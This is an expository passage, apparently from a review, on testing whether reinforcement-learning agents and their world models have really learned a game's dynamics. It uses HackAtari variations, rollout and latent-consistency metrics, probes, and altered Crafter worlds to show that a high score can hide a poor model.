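An agent may also have learned something other than what its score suggests, even about the game it was tested in. Delfosse and colleagues built HackAtari to find such cases. They identified the memory cells that hold an object's position, speed or colour in an Atari game, and overwrote them during play to create variations of the game. The original version had 50 variations of 16 games, and by the time of the study by Blüml and colleagues there were more than 200, covering over 30 games. Most variations make the game easier or should make no difference to a player who understands it.

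In the best-known variation, the Pong opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent hits it back. The ball behaves as before, so an agent that tracks the ball should have no trouble. The table gives the scores that Blüml and colleagues report, on Pong's scale from −21 to 21. The agents were not trained on the altered game, so this is a zero-shot test. Like PPO, DQN and IMPALA learn without a world model.

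| Player | Original Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Two agents given object masks instead of raw pixels | 18 and 19 | 12 and 12 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

PPO and DQN had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which works well in the original game because the opponent follows the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains that the paddle's position is correlated with the ball's but does not determine it, so a policy based on the ball's own position and speed would still work if the opponent changed. Maps of which parts of the image influence the agent did not reveal the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would also expect with a sound policy.

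A fall in score could also mean that the altered game is harder. Delfosse and colleagues had already checked this by training PPO on the altered Pong from the start. That agent scored 18.1 on the altered game, whereas PPO trained on the original scored −12.6 on it. PPO can therefore learn to play the altered game well, and the loss comes from what the agent learned in the original.

As a further check, Blüml and colleagues tested people on 15 games, with one variation of each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in one and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze. In Freeway, where the player leads a chicken across a busy road, stopping all the cars raised the human average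 from 18 to 36, while DQN's score fell from 27 to 0.

IMPALA stayed above the expert human level on average across a larger set of variations, but even its performance fell by more than 50% on 10 of these 15 games. The other agents that learn from pixels did worse. SCoBots, which apply decision trees to the properties of objects, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15. Object-based agents were largely unaffected by changes of colour. In Breakout, for example, turning the paddle and ball red cut PPO's score from 391 to 4, while an agent that saw simple masks of the objects went from 259 to 256. When the objects' behaviour changed, the object-based agents often failed too.

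The percentages can be misleading. Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play, then divide the change by the player's original margin over random play. On this measure, PPO lost 85% in Pong and people gained 55%, but the people gained only three points and were still losing badly. PPO scored −15 after the game was changed, which is about what people scored in the original game. In Asterix, another of the games, even random play rose from 219 points to 2,063, which suggests that the variation awards more points.

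The comparison with people also has weaknesses. People had 15 minutes to learn the variation, while the agents could not learn during the test. The variation always came last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of the human improvement may be due to that practice. There were only about nine participants per game, and the paper gives their total as 128 in some places and 134 in another. Blüml and colleagues also picked variations on which most agents did badly and people seemed likely to do well, so the 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often an arbitrary small change would defeat IMPALA. The results do show that an agent can score highly in a fixed game without having grasped it, and the evidence is particularly good for Pong.

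### Agents that learn a world model

The HackAtari results are only indirect evidence about world models, because the agents Blüml and colleagues name are mostly model-free and include none from the Dreamer family. But a world model could make the same mistake by predicting the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and its predictions would be accurate in every recording of the original game.

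The closest equivalent for a Dreamer agent is a test by Tang and colleagues, who moved DreamerV3 from Crafter to the altered worlds of Mars. The agent's average reward fell from 11.5 in the default world to 5.3 with changed terrain and 1.2 with all three kinds of change. The changes in Mars are not limited to ones that simplify the game, so some of this loss may be due to greater difficulty.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, kept the game's rules the same and changed the policy. They trained five agents that learn with world models, including DreamerV3, until the agents played Pong about as well as published results. They then froze each world model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it alone, and tested that policy in the real game. For DreamerV3, the score fell from −5.5 with the original agent to −20.9 with the new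 policy. For an agent called STORM, it fell from 18.7 to −21.0, the lowest score possible, and the other three lost about 30 points each. Across a standard set of 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3 and in all 26 for STORM.

So an agent's success does not show that its world model is accurate. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, argues the opposite, that learning successful behaviour purely within a world model demonstrates that the model represents the environment accurately. But such an agent keeps collecting real data as it trains, so Lu and colleagues suggest that its model may only need to be right near the situations that the current policy reaches, and for a short time. When they froze the models at earlier stages of training, DreamerV3 and one other agent got worse, as this explanation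 predicts, but the remaining three showed a weaker effect, no effect or no clear pattern. They trained each agent only once, so the size of any single drop is uncertain, though the pattern across games and agents is hard to attribute to chance.

Their test shows that a poor model can get a good score even when the rules stay the same. It does not show how a Dreamer agent would cope with the motionless opponent in Pong.

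### Games that a language model has read about

Language models raise a separate problem because their training data may include manuals, guides and forum discussions about games such as Pong, Minecraft and Montezuma's Revenge. If a model writes an accurate program of one of these games after being shown a few minutes of play, it may have inferred the rules from the play or reproduced them from its training data. The score is the same in both cases, but the model can't rely on such data in a warehouse that nobody has written about.

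Knowing about a game does not guarantee playing it well. In *Memento 3* (2026), a language model that chose each action in Pong directly, with no world model, scored −19. But it had no memory between frames, and a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so the score is little evidence of how much the model knew. Prior knowledge probably matters more for a system that writes down rules, because a remembered rule can fill a gap in the recordings.

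A simple first check is to ask the language model for the rules before giving it any recordings of play. If it already produces the right program, the recordings added little. Changing the rules is a stronger check, because memorized rules then give wrong predictions. *PoE-World* (2025) tests a system that combines small programs written by a language model into a world model. The experiments cover Pong, Montezuma's Revenge and an altered version of each, and the system did better than the other agents on all four games when data were scarce. A model can still predict much of an altered game from memory if most of the original rules remain, so it helps to examine the errors too. A model that predicts the published rule where the new one applies is probably relying on memory. Some of the worlds in Mars go further and contradict common sense, so prior knowledge becomes a handicap.

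### What games do better than other tests

Games are still useful test environments despite what they leave out. The Pong result is convincing because only the opponent's behaviour changed, and because training a new agent could confirm that the altered game was playable. Delfosse and colleagues also removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, in which the player has to reach a baby kangaroo. PPO trained on the original game scored 0 in this safer version, but so did PPO trained on the safer version, so the Kangaroo result is weaker evidence of how well the original agent adapts.

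Other environments allow equally precise changes to the physics. *SPARTAN* (2024) uses a version of Pong in which the experimenter can add gravity or change how the ball bounces off the paddles. Its second environment has separate settings that switch off gravity, make the walls more elastic or disable a cannon. A richer environment is not always a better test, because visual complexity and complicated physics can obscure whether an agent learns quickly and generalises. *AXIOM* (2025) therefore introduces ten deliberately plain games.

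Such control is hard to get outside a game. If the developers of the warehouse robot suspect that it finds the packing station by following the workers, they can freeze the workers in the game and leave everything else unchanged. If the workers in the real building stood still, the bins would also stop filling and the aisles would stay blocked, so the developers couldn't tell which of these changes had caused a fall in deliveries.

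## Measuring the model as well as the score

An agent's return depends on its world model, but also on its policy, its planner and the real data it collected, and a single number can't separate their effects. The Pong agents that Lu and colleagues tested scored well even though their models were too poor to train a new policy. An agent with a good model can also get a low return because its planner searches badly. A return also covers only the situations that one policy reaches. An evaluator has to test the model's predictions directly to find out whether it would serve another policy, or which of its rules is wrong.

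### One-step error

The easiest test compares the model's predicted next states with the recorded ones, using transitions that the model did not train on. It estimates the average of the one-step error that the simulation lemma starts from. It quickly reveals rules that are wrong in common situations. For example, if a model of the grid game predicts that a move covers two cells, nearly every recorded move contradicts it.

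A low error means little without a baseline, because most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next. If 99% of pixels do not change between frames, a program that copies the last frame gets 99% of pixels right. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example for models that predict moves in a game. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

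Recordings also show only the action the agent took. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a model can achieve low error by continuing the visible motion while barely responding to the action. Suppose the warehouse robot always brakes near a wall. A model can then predict the slowdown from the wall alone, and it will predict the same slowdown for a robot that accelerates. An evaluator can catch this by running the model from one state with several actions and comparing its predictions with a simulator's.

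Even a model that does respond to actions may plan badly. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three saved versions of LeWorldModel, or LeWM, a latent model that learns by predicting its own codes. On a navigation task called TwoRoom, the largest one-step error among them was about seven times the smallest. The more accurate versions planned better for nearby goals, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions for distant ones. The versions also differed in how many past frames they used, so accuracy may not be the cause, and this is only one task. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) follows up the same reproduction, in which planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. It attributes the failures on distant goals to the quantity that the planner minimises, not to the predictions. If that is right, those failures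 are weak evidence about the model's quality.

### Rollout error by horizon

A rollout test starts the model from a true state, gives it a recorded series of actions and compares its predictions with the recording at each step. This shows how fast small errors build up.

*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to one physical rule at a time. In a game such as Minecraft, gravity, block shapes and tools all interact, so a bad prediction does not show which rule the model got wrong. The paper's ten physics tasks isolate situations such as free fall, a swinging pendulum or an elastic collision. The tasks have no reward, and the model receives the complete physical state. Li and colleagues trained four types of model on the same randomly collected episodes, gave each model ten true steps and measured its mean squared error over the next 90. They also included established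 tasks such as Pong. The table shows some of the results, which can be compared only within a column because the units differ between columns.

| Model | Pong | Spinning body | Circular motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network from DreamerV3 | 1,094.9 | 341.6 | 0.823 |
| Transformer | 545.7 | 64.1 | 0.978 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 332.8 | 2.32 | 0.018 |
| MoSim | 2,683.9 | 0.632 | 0.0012 |

MoSim predicts how fast the state is changing, which suits smooth physical motion. It was the best of the four models on both physics tasks in the table and the worst on Pong. Li and colleagues suggest that changes in Pong may be too abrupt for it. A ranking of models on one kind of dynamics may therefore not hold for another.

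How the error changes over a rollout also matters. MoSim's short-term error was fairly low but grew exponentially as rollouts got longer, so a test that stopped early would have made the model look more accurate than it was. On the spinning task, errors eventually fell, probably because the body came to rest and became easy to predict. A single average over 90 steps would hide both patterns. The tasks are deterministic and fully observed, so they do not test whether a model can infer a hidden rule. Rollout error also does not show whether a mistake would change an agent's decision.

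### Latent rollout consistency

Every latent model has its own code for the physical state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, therefore define accuracy in a way that works for any code. Let r(s) be the code that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s, let f be the real transition and f̂ the learned one. A model is *faithful* if it meets two conditions. The first, for every state and action, is

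f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

The left side encodes the state and then predicts, while the right side lets the environment take the step and then encodes the result. The second condition is that no two states share a code, so the encoder loses no information.

To measure the first condition, they encode the start of an episode, let the model predict H steps ahead under the recorded actions, and compare its predicted code ẑ with the code z that the encoder produces from the real observations. *Latent rollout consistency*, or LRC, is the R² of that comparison:

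LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

The sums run over all test episodes and all numbers in the code, and z̄ is the average code at that step. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score means worse than always predicting the average.

The second condition is necessary because a model can make prediction easy by discarding information. Suppose an encoder for the grid game keeps only the agent's row. If the agent never slips, the model can predict the next row exactly, and LRC is 100%. But the two rocks are in the same row, so the model can't tell them apart.

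Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). DreamerV3 learns from rewards and rebuilds images. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards but does not rebuild images. LeWM does neither, and a separate planner uses it after training. For each task, they trained four copies of each model on the true physical state and four on images. They measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions, and measured return separately.

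DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could achieve high returns with image input even though their rollouts were poor after a few steps. On CartPole, the predictions of all three image-based models diverged from the real trajectory within 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds. The table compares models that received the true state with two that received a single image plus the true speeds of the cart and pole.

| CartPole model | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Return |
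|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and speeds | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, one image and speeds | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

In the last two rows, LeWM has much better rollouts than TD-MPC2 but less than a quarter of its return. TD-MPC2's policy and value networks may compensate for its poor predictions, or the task may allow shortcuts. LeWM has no such networks, and swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps, so even an LRC of 94.4% at that horizon may not be enough. LeWM's return also depends on the planner. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tried several planners and got higher returns when the planner measured distance to the goal in decoded physical quantities instead of in the latent code.

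The comparison between models is not quite fair. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random behaviour as the test episodes, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from episodes generated by their own policies. Their low LRC may therefore partly reflect situations that those policies seldom reach. This does not fully explain why they scored lower with images than with true states, since the test episodes were the same in both cases.

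The study is a preprint on three small tasks with deterministic dynamics. It presents the results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, and does not claim that every latent model fails this way. When dynamics are random, even a perfect model can have an LRC of 0. Suppose every test episode begins with the same move, which succeeds nine times in ten. The best prediction is the average result, 0.9, and its squared error equals the variance of the outcomes, which gives an LRC of 0. A hidden context has the same effect. Before the first strike in the hammer game, the best possible prediction is an even chance of diamond or dust. To use LRC when the rules change, an evaluator would have to start the rollout after the model has seen enough of the episode to identify the current rules.

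### Decoding physical quantities

Researchers test what a code contains by freezing the model and training a small separate network, called a *probe*, to use the code to predict a known quantity such as the pole's angle. A probe can reveal missing information that a rollout score would not, such as the missing column in the grid game example.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control network trained on shuffled answers. For positions and angles, the error was 0–7% in most conditions and differed little between models given images and those given true states. For velocities it was 3–22%, and models given the true state did much better than those given images. As in Pong, a single image does not show motion, so the model must infer speed from several frames. With only one frame, the velocity error of TD-MPC2 and LeWM rose to about 130%. Supplying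 the true speeds cut it to 1–2%. For TD-MPC2 with three frames, adding the speeds also raised LRC at ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8%, but it did not help DreamerV3.

Missing speeds are only part of the problem. In another CartPole experiment, LeWM received the full physical state, scrambled by up to three layers of an invertible function, so no information was lost. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer but failed with two or three. The probe's position error was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two, so an error that looks small may still matter.

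A model can get good probe results and still have the wrong dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this with a planner that used the real CartPole simulator in place of a learned model. When they added noise to the simulated transitions but left the encoding intact, probes still decoded every quantity perfectly while the return fell. When they corrupted the encoder instead, decoding stayed accurate and returns could stay high while LRC collapsed. A poor probe result can also mislead, because a linear probe may miss information that a more flexible one finds. Probes also require someone to know which quantities matter and to have measured them, so training a probe for the slipperiness of the warehouse floor would require recording it first.

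### Different routes to the same state

An agent that reaches the brown rock has the same options whether it went straight up or detoured through the middle column. A model that represents the board coherently should therefore make the same predictions after either route. Vafa and colleagues turned this into a test for sequence models. Their *compression* measure checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes to one state, and their *distinction* measure checks whether it allows different continuations after routes to different states. An evaluator needs both, because the random program for dropping disks passes the first perfectly and fails the second.

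In their main experiment, the researchers generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next turn. The network trained on shortest paths almost always predicted a legal turn. On new pairs of start and end points, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a probe could identify the current intersection from its internal representation 91% of the time. But it scored only 0.10 on the compression measure, where a coherent map scores 1. The researchers also drew the map implied by the routes of a network trained on random walks, and its streets ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another.

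Vafa and colleagues used detours to test the practical effect of inconsistency between routes. With some probability at each turn, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it rated lowest. The share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% without detours to 66% when 1% of turns were detours, and to 6% when 10% were. The network trained on random walks had a compression score of only 0.50, but 51% of its routes were still valid when 75% of turns were detours, so inconsistency does not always do much harm. The test also requires complete knowledge of a deterministic world with finitely many states, which is available for a street map but not for a warehouse.

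Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what a model assumes when it learns a new task from little data in a sequel, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets in orbit, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets, but it did this poorly. When they searched for the formula that best matched its force predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and some did not involve distance. The same search recovered the right law every time from a comparison network given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself worked.

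This test can reveal that a model's accurate predictions rest on rules that do not extend to related questions. Failing it does not mean the original predictions are wrong, since a model might predict orbits well and still be hard to retrain to predict forces. In the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues found a possible reason for such failures: their networks had learned about as much of the board as their original task required. When retrained to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

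### Usefulness for decisions

An agent may need only the part of the dynamics that its task uses, so requiring a model to reproduce all of the dynamics can be too strict. According to the theory of *value equivalence*, a model can support good decisions if it preserves the quantities needed to calculate the value of the agent's choices.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task, and the others describe distractors. Wang and colleagues measure the error of a rollout of H steps as

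(1/H) · Σ_t Σ_j w_j (ŝ_{t,j} − s_{t,j})²

where s_{t,j} is the true value of number j at step t, ŝ_{t,j} is the prediction, and the weight w_j reflects how much a change in that number alters the best achievable return. Distractors have weight zero. Across 55 models, total error had only a weak rank correlation with planning success (−0.25), while the weighted error had a strong one (−0.84). Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but one succeeded in 97% of episodes and the other in 37%.

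This result follows partly from the design, because the planner valued predicted states with an exact table that ignores the distractors. Errors in predicting the distractors therefore could not affect its choices. The experiment shows how misleading total error can be, but not how often it is misleading in practice. The weights also came from a complete solution of the task, and Wang and colleagues reported a negative result when they estimated the weights from a learned model instead.

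The reply is convincing when the task is fixed, but much weaker when the task or the rules may change. In a second version of the grid, a previously irrelevant colour determines which of two goals is safe, and the ranking of the models reverses. In the hammer game, an error about the grey rock is harmless only until the rocks switch. A developer who relies on this reply therefore has to specify which changes the agent will face.

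A more direct test lets the model choose among plans and measures the real result. In *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, the model predicts the rewards of five action sequences whose real rewards are already known. The model's *normalised regret* is the gap in real reward between the best sequence and the one it picked, divided by the gap between the best and a random sequence. In one example, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five rewards are 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33, the last from the random sequence. A model that picks the second-best sequence has a regret of (620 − 272)/(620 − 33), or 0.59. Picking one of the five blindly would give an average regret of 0.58, so in this example a regret well below 1 can still be no better than guessing.

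A model can pick the best plan by luck, so Reka separately measures the error in the model's predicted rewards. The test is *open-loop*, meaning the model chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance and doesn't respond to their results. The test can't show how errors would accumulate over a long task.

When a planner chooses a bad plan, an evaluator needs to know whether the cause was the model's predictions or the way the planner scores outcomes. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) runs 128 candidate plans in the simulator and repeats the choice using their true outcomes instead of the predicted ones. If the planner now chooses well, the predictions were at fault. If it still chooses badly, the scoring is at fault, and a more accurate model would not help.

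Reducing the largest part of the prediction error may not improve planning either. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into a part shared by all candidate plans and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differing part ranked the plans better than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. These corrections were artificial and relied on knowing the true outcomes. Changing how the models were trained improved some of the measurements, but the researchers could not confirm that it made agents plan better.

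### Looking right and behaving right

With models that generate video, a realistic picture can become another substitute for accuracy. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared driving models on both appearance and behaviour. In one test, an existing driving planner watched the generated video and proposed a path. When its choices had no effect on the simulated car, five models scored 71–79% for safe, comfortable progress. When its choices steered the car, and so determined what the model had to show next, the planner completed only 7–14% of the route before colliding, leaving the road or running out of time. The earlier scores gave almost no indication of these failures, though the planner may have caused some of them, since it can make mistakes even with real images.

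A mostly different group of models showed a similar gap between how real their videos looked to people and how well an object detector worked on them. Human raters gave OpenDWM the highest score for realism, though only 2.76 out of 10. A detector trained on real driving data scored 22.0% on OpenDWM's videos and 33.2% on those of DiST-4D, which the raters found slightly less realistic. DiST-4D receives some real frames as input, which may account for part of its lead.

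Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *World Reasoning Arena*, tested whether video models stay consistent over nine rounds of actions and whether they help a planner. Every model became less consistent over the rounds, and the worst, WAN 2.1, fell from about 90% to 30%. Average consistency was a poor guide to how much a model helped the planner. The models Cosmos 2 and PAN scored 59.2 and 64.1 for consistency, but in 15 household tasks Cosmos 2 did not improve the planner's success rate, while PAN raised it by 26.7 percentage points, or four more successes. In 47 simpler tabletop tasks, Cosmos 2 raised the rate by 4.3 points (two more successes) and PAN by 23.4 (eleven more). The team that designed the benchmark also built PAN and relied on human assessment of success, so an independent repeat would be more informative than the exact margins.

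## Testing agents on rules that change between episodes

Low prediction error under one set of rules is weak evidence of how an agent will behave under another. To test this, an evaluator has to let the agent learn some rules, change them between episodes and observe how it responds. Such a test is easy to run, but the result is also easy to misread. A lower score may mean that the agent still relies on an outdated model, or only that the task is harder under the new rules. A quick recovery may mean that the agent adapted well, or that someone told it what had changed.

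### Designing the test

Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot want to know how it would cope with a newly polished floor. They first choose which rule to change, here the probability that a move slips, and keep everything else the same, so that only this change can cause a fall in the score.

They then decide how large the change should be. Total variation distance measures different changes on a common scale. Raising the slip probability from 10% to 30% is a change of 0.2, and swapping the two rocks is a change of 1. Testing several sizes shows how large a change must be before the agent starts to fail. It also matters whether the new value lies within the range the agent trained on.

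The developers also choose how much to tell the agent. If they state the new rule, the test measures only whether the agent can use it. An agent that can't read can instead receive the slip probability as an extra input. If the developers announce a change without describing it, the agent also has to identify the new rule, and if they say nothing, it has to notice the change as well. Running all three versions shows which of these steps an agent fails at.

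A result means little without the number of episodes behind it and a list of what the agent may carry from one episode to the next, such as notes, a memory or newly trained parameters. A robot that recovers after a million steps of retraining might still be useless the morning after the dynamics change.

The test also needs a *control agent* of the same design, trained from scratch on the new rules, to show how hard those rules are. Delfosse and colleagues used one for the altered Pong. A second control agent stays under the old rules throughout, to show how much scores vary without a rule change and how often an agent reports a change that didn't happen.

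### Four measures of adaptation

Suppose each episode is a shift in which a robot has 100 bins to deliver. In the invented results below, the floor is normal for five episodes, slippery for the next eight, and then normal again. A control robot trained on the slippery floor delivers 85 of the 100 bins there.

| Episode | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
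| Floor | Old | New | New | New | New | New | New | New | New | Old |
| Bins delivered | 91 on average | 40 | 46 | 55 | 68 | 79 | 84 | 83 | 85 | 73 |

The *zero-shot drop* is the old average minus the score in the first episode under the new rules, or 91 − 40 = 51. The control delivers 6 fewer bins than the robot did before the change, so the harder floor accounts for about 6 of the 51 points. The other 45 come from what the robot had learned on the old floor.

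*Episodes to recover* is the number of episodes the agent needs to reach a chosen standard and stay there. If the standard is 95% of the control's score for three episodes in a row, the robot must deliver at least 80.75 bins in each. It first does this in episode 11, so it recovers in the sixth episode after the change. If the standard were 95% of its own old average, it would need 86.45 bins and would never recover, even though it eventually delivers as many bins as the control.

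*Detection delay* is the time between the change and the agent's first report of it. If the floor becomes slippery in episode 6 and the robot first reports it in episode 8, the delay is two episodes. To measure this, the evaluator has to give the agent a way to report a change, or decide in advance which behaviour counts as a report, such as braking earlier. An agent that adjusts a little after every slip might recover without reporting a change. An agent that reports a change in every episode has a delay of zero, so the evaluator also needs to measure its rate of false alarms.

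When the rules involve chance, even a perfect detector needs time to recognize a change. A slip is three times as likely on the new floor as on the old one (0.3 against 0.1), and a clean move is 7/9 as likely (0.7 against 0.9). Ten typical moves on the new floor contain three slips and seven clean moves, so they multiply the odds that the floor has changed by 3³ × (7/9)⁷, or about 4.6. A robot that starts at even odds needs about 20 moves to reach odds of 20 to 1. If it starts with a 1% chance that the floor has changed, it needs about 50 moves to reach the same odds. An evaluator should compare the measured delay with this minimum rather than with zero. In the hammer game, the minimum is one blow, because the new result is impossible under the old rules.

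*Loss on the old rules* is the earlier average score under the old rules minus the score when those rules return, here 91 − 73 = 18. The robot may have forgotten how to drive on the old floor, or it may still be able to but not yet have detected that the floor has changed back. To find out which, the developers can repeat the last episode and tell the robot which floor it is on. If it then scores near 91, it had not forgotten how to drive on the old floor.

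### Crafter with altered rules

In Mars, a survival game that Tang and colleagues built from Crafter, changes to the terrain affect where materials are found and whether they are dangerous to walk on. Lava, for example, may be safe. Changes to the survival rules affect which creatures attack and what the agent can eat. Changes to the crafting rules affect what each material yields, which tool the agent needs to mine it, and what materials a table or furnace requires. A program checks that every achievement remains possible and rejects, for example, a world where collecting wood requires a wooden pickaxe. Skilled Crafter players who tried the test worlds earned rewards of 16 to 18 after five episodes, with 22 achievements available.

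The researchers trained separate DreamerV3 agents for a million steps each, one in ordinary Crafter and one in each of seven altered worlds. They then tested the agent from ordinary Crafter in the altered worlds without further training. The agents trained in those worlds can serve as controls.

| What differs from Crafter | Score, trained in this world | Reward, trained in this world | Score, trained only in Crafter | Reward, trained only in Crafter |
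|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.2% | 11.5 | 14.2% | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 13.0% | 9.3 | 6.8% | 5.3 |
| Survival | 10.8% | 8.6 | 8.7% | 6.4 |
| Crafting | 12.1% | 8.8 | 3.4% | 3.0 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.9% | 7.1 | 3.8% | 3.8 |
| Terrain and crafting | 4.2% | 6.6 | 2.4% | 3.5 |
| Survival and crafting | 15.9% | 9.6 | 2.3% | 2.2 |
| All three | 4.0% | 5.1 | 1.1% | 1.2 |

With only the crafting rules changed, the Crafter agent's reward fell by 8.5. The control's reward was 2.7 lower than in ordinary Crafter, so the harder world does not explain the other 5.8 points. With all three kinds of change, the agent's reward fell by 10.3 and the control's was 6.4 lower, which leaves 3.9 points. The Crafter agent did worst in that world, but its earlier training prepared it least well for the world with changed survival and crafting rules, where it earned 7.4 less than the control. This split between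 the effects of a harder world and of earlier training is rough, because the controls might have earned more with longer training.

The control in that same world scored 15.9%, compared with 14.2% in ordinary Crafter. This is only weak evidence that the altered world was easier, because the difference is within the reported spread and the average reward, which gives rare achievements no extra weight, was lower than in Crafter (9.6 against 11.5). Still, altered rules are not always harder to learn, because some alterations shorten a task. In the world with only the crafting rules changed, an agent can mine diamonds by hand, and one of the language-model agents collected diamonds there more often than in Crafter. The table covers only one world for each combination of changes, so it can't show that new crafting rules are generally worse than new terrain.

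### Language-model agents in Mars

Tang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 agents that receive a text description of the screen. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions and has access only to its most recent steps. The skill-library agent stores plans that worked during five learning episodes. In ordinary Crafter, the two earned similar average rewards of 7.7 and 8.0. When the crafting rules changed, ReAct's reward fell to 5.0 and the skill-library agent's to 1.5.

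The skill library stored successful plans without checking why they had worked. In this world, where wood comes from grass, the agent planned to get wood from a tree, happened to mine some grass, received wood and saved the plan about the tree. A third agent, *induction from reflection*, therefore writes down possible rules after each attempt at a subgoal. It earned 5.6 with changed crafting rules, well above the skill library but only 0.6 above ReAct, a difference smaller than the variation between trials. After five episodes, its list contained at most 28% of the true rules, and at most 68% of the listed rules were correct, as judged by GPT-4.

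Another experiment separated finding the rules from using them. In the world with changed survival and crafting rules, putting the rules in ReAct's prompt raised its score from 1.3% to 9.2% and its reward from 1.5 to 4.9. Much of its trouble was therefore in finding the rules. But with the rules in its prompt, ReAct earned 7.9 in ordinary Crafter, and DreamerV3 earned 9.6 in the altered world, so ReAct also had some trouble using the changed rules.

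GPT-4 already answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter correctly, and adding the game's rules to ReAct's prompt made little difference in most worlds. In the world where the crafting rules had changed, adding the original rules cut the reward from 5.0 to 1.8.

Mars mainly tests whether an agent can learn a new world, not whether it notices an unannounced change. Each world's rules stay fixed while the agent plays, and ReAct is told in its instructions that some of the game's mechanics differ from Minecraft's. GPT-4 learned the old rules only from text it was trained on before the test, so there is no moment of change from which to measure how long the agent takes to notice. The test of DreamerV3 trained on Crafter comes closer, but that agent received no training under the new rules, so the test measures the zero-shot drop in performance but not the recovery time.

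### Correcting a language model with learned rules

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used Mars to test an agent that checks its plans against a world model. A language model predicts whether a proposed action will succeed. The system compares such predictions with what happened and has a language model extract rules from the record. It turns the rules into short programs, such as one that predicts failure for any attempt to make a tool with no table nearby. To keep the collection small, it repeatedly selects the rule that corrects the most remaining errors. If a rule contradicts the language model's prediction about an action, the rule overrides it, and the agent receives the reason and a suggestion for a better action.

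This agent took 5,600 steps in the game, about 0.6% of the million DreamerV3 took. In the world with changed survival rules, it scored 50.8%, while the DreamerV3 agent that trained there scored 10.8%. It also did better in ordinary Crafter (20.3% against 14.2%) and with changed terrain (27.8% against 13.0%). It did worse with changed crafting rules (9.3% against 12.1%) and with all three changes combined (2.2% against 4.0%).

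WALL-E 2.0 averages 15.2% over the seven altered worlds and DreamerV3 9.7%, but the whole lead comes from the survival world. Without that world, the averages are 9.3% and 9.5%. Roughly matching DreamerV3 on so little experience is still impressive, although a language model starts with a lot of knowledge that DreamerV3 has to learn from pictures.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent struggled with several simultaneous changes because its rules suit specific mechanics and can't express more complex ones. Another reason may be that the model predicts only whether an action will succeed. In a world where stone yields diamonds, it can correctly predict that mining stone will succeed without predicting that the agent will receive diamonds. The system also keeps a graph of what each item requires, which may supply some of the missing information.

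The learned rules eventually corrected 92.3% of a set of the language model's wrong predictions, and the average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7 over the same period. The percentage does not count correct predictions that a bad rule might spoil, so it does not measure the accuracy of the whole model. Even with these corrections, the average reward was only 1.3 in the world with all three changes.

### Detecting a change in AutumnBench

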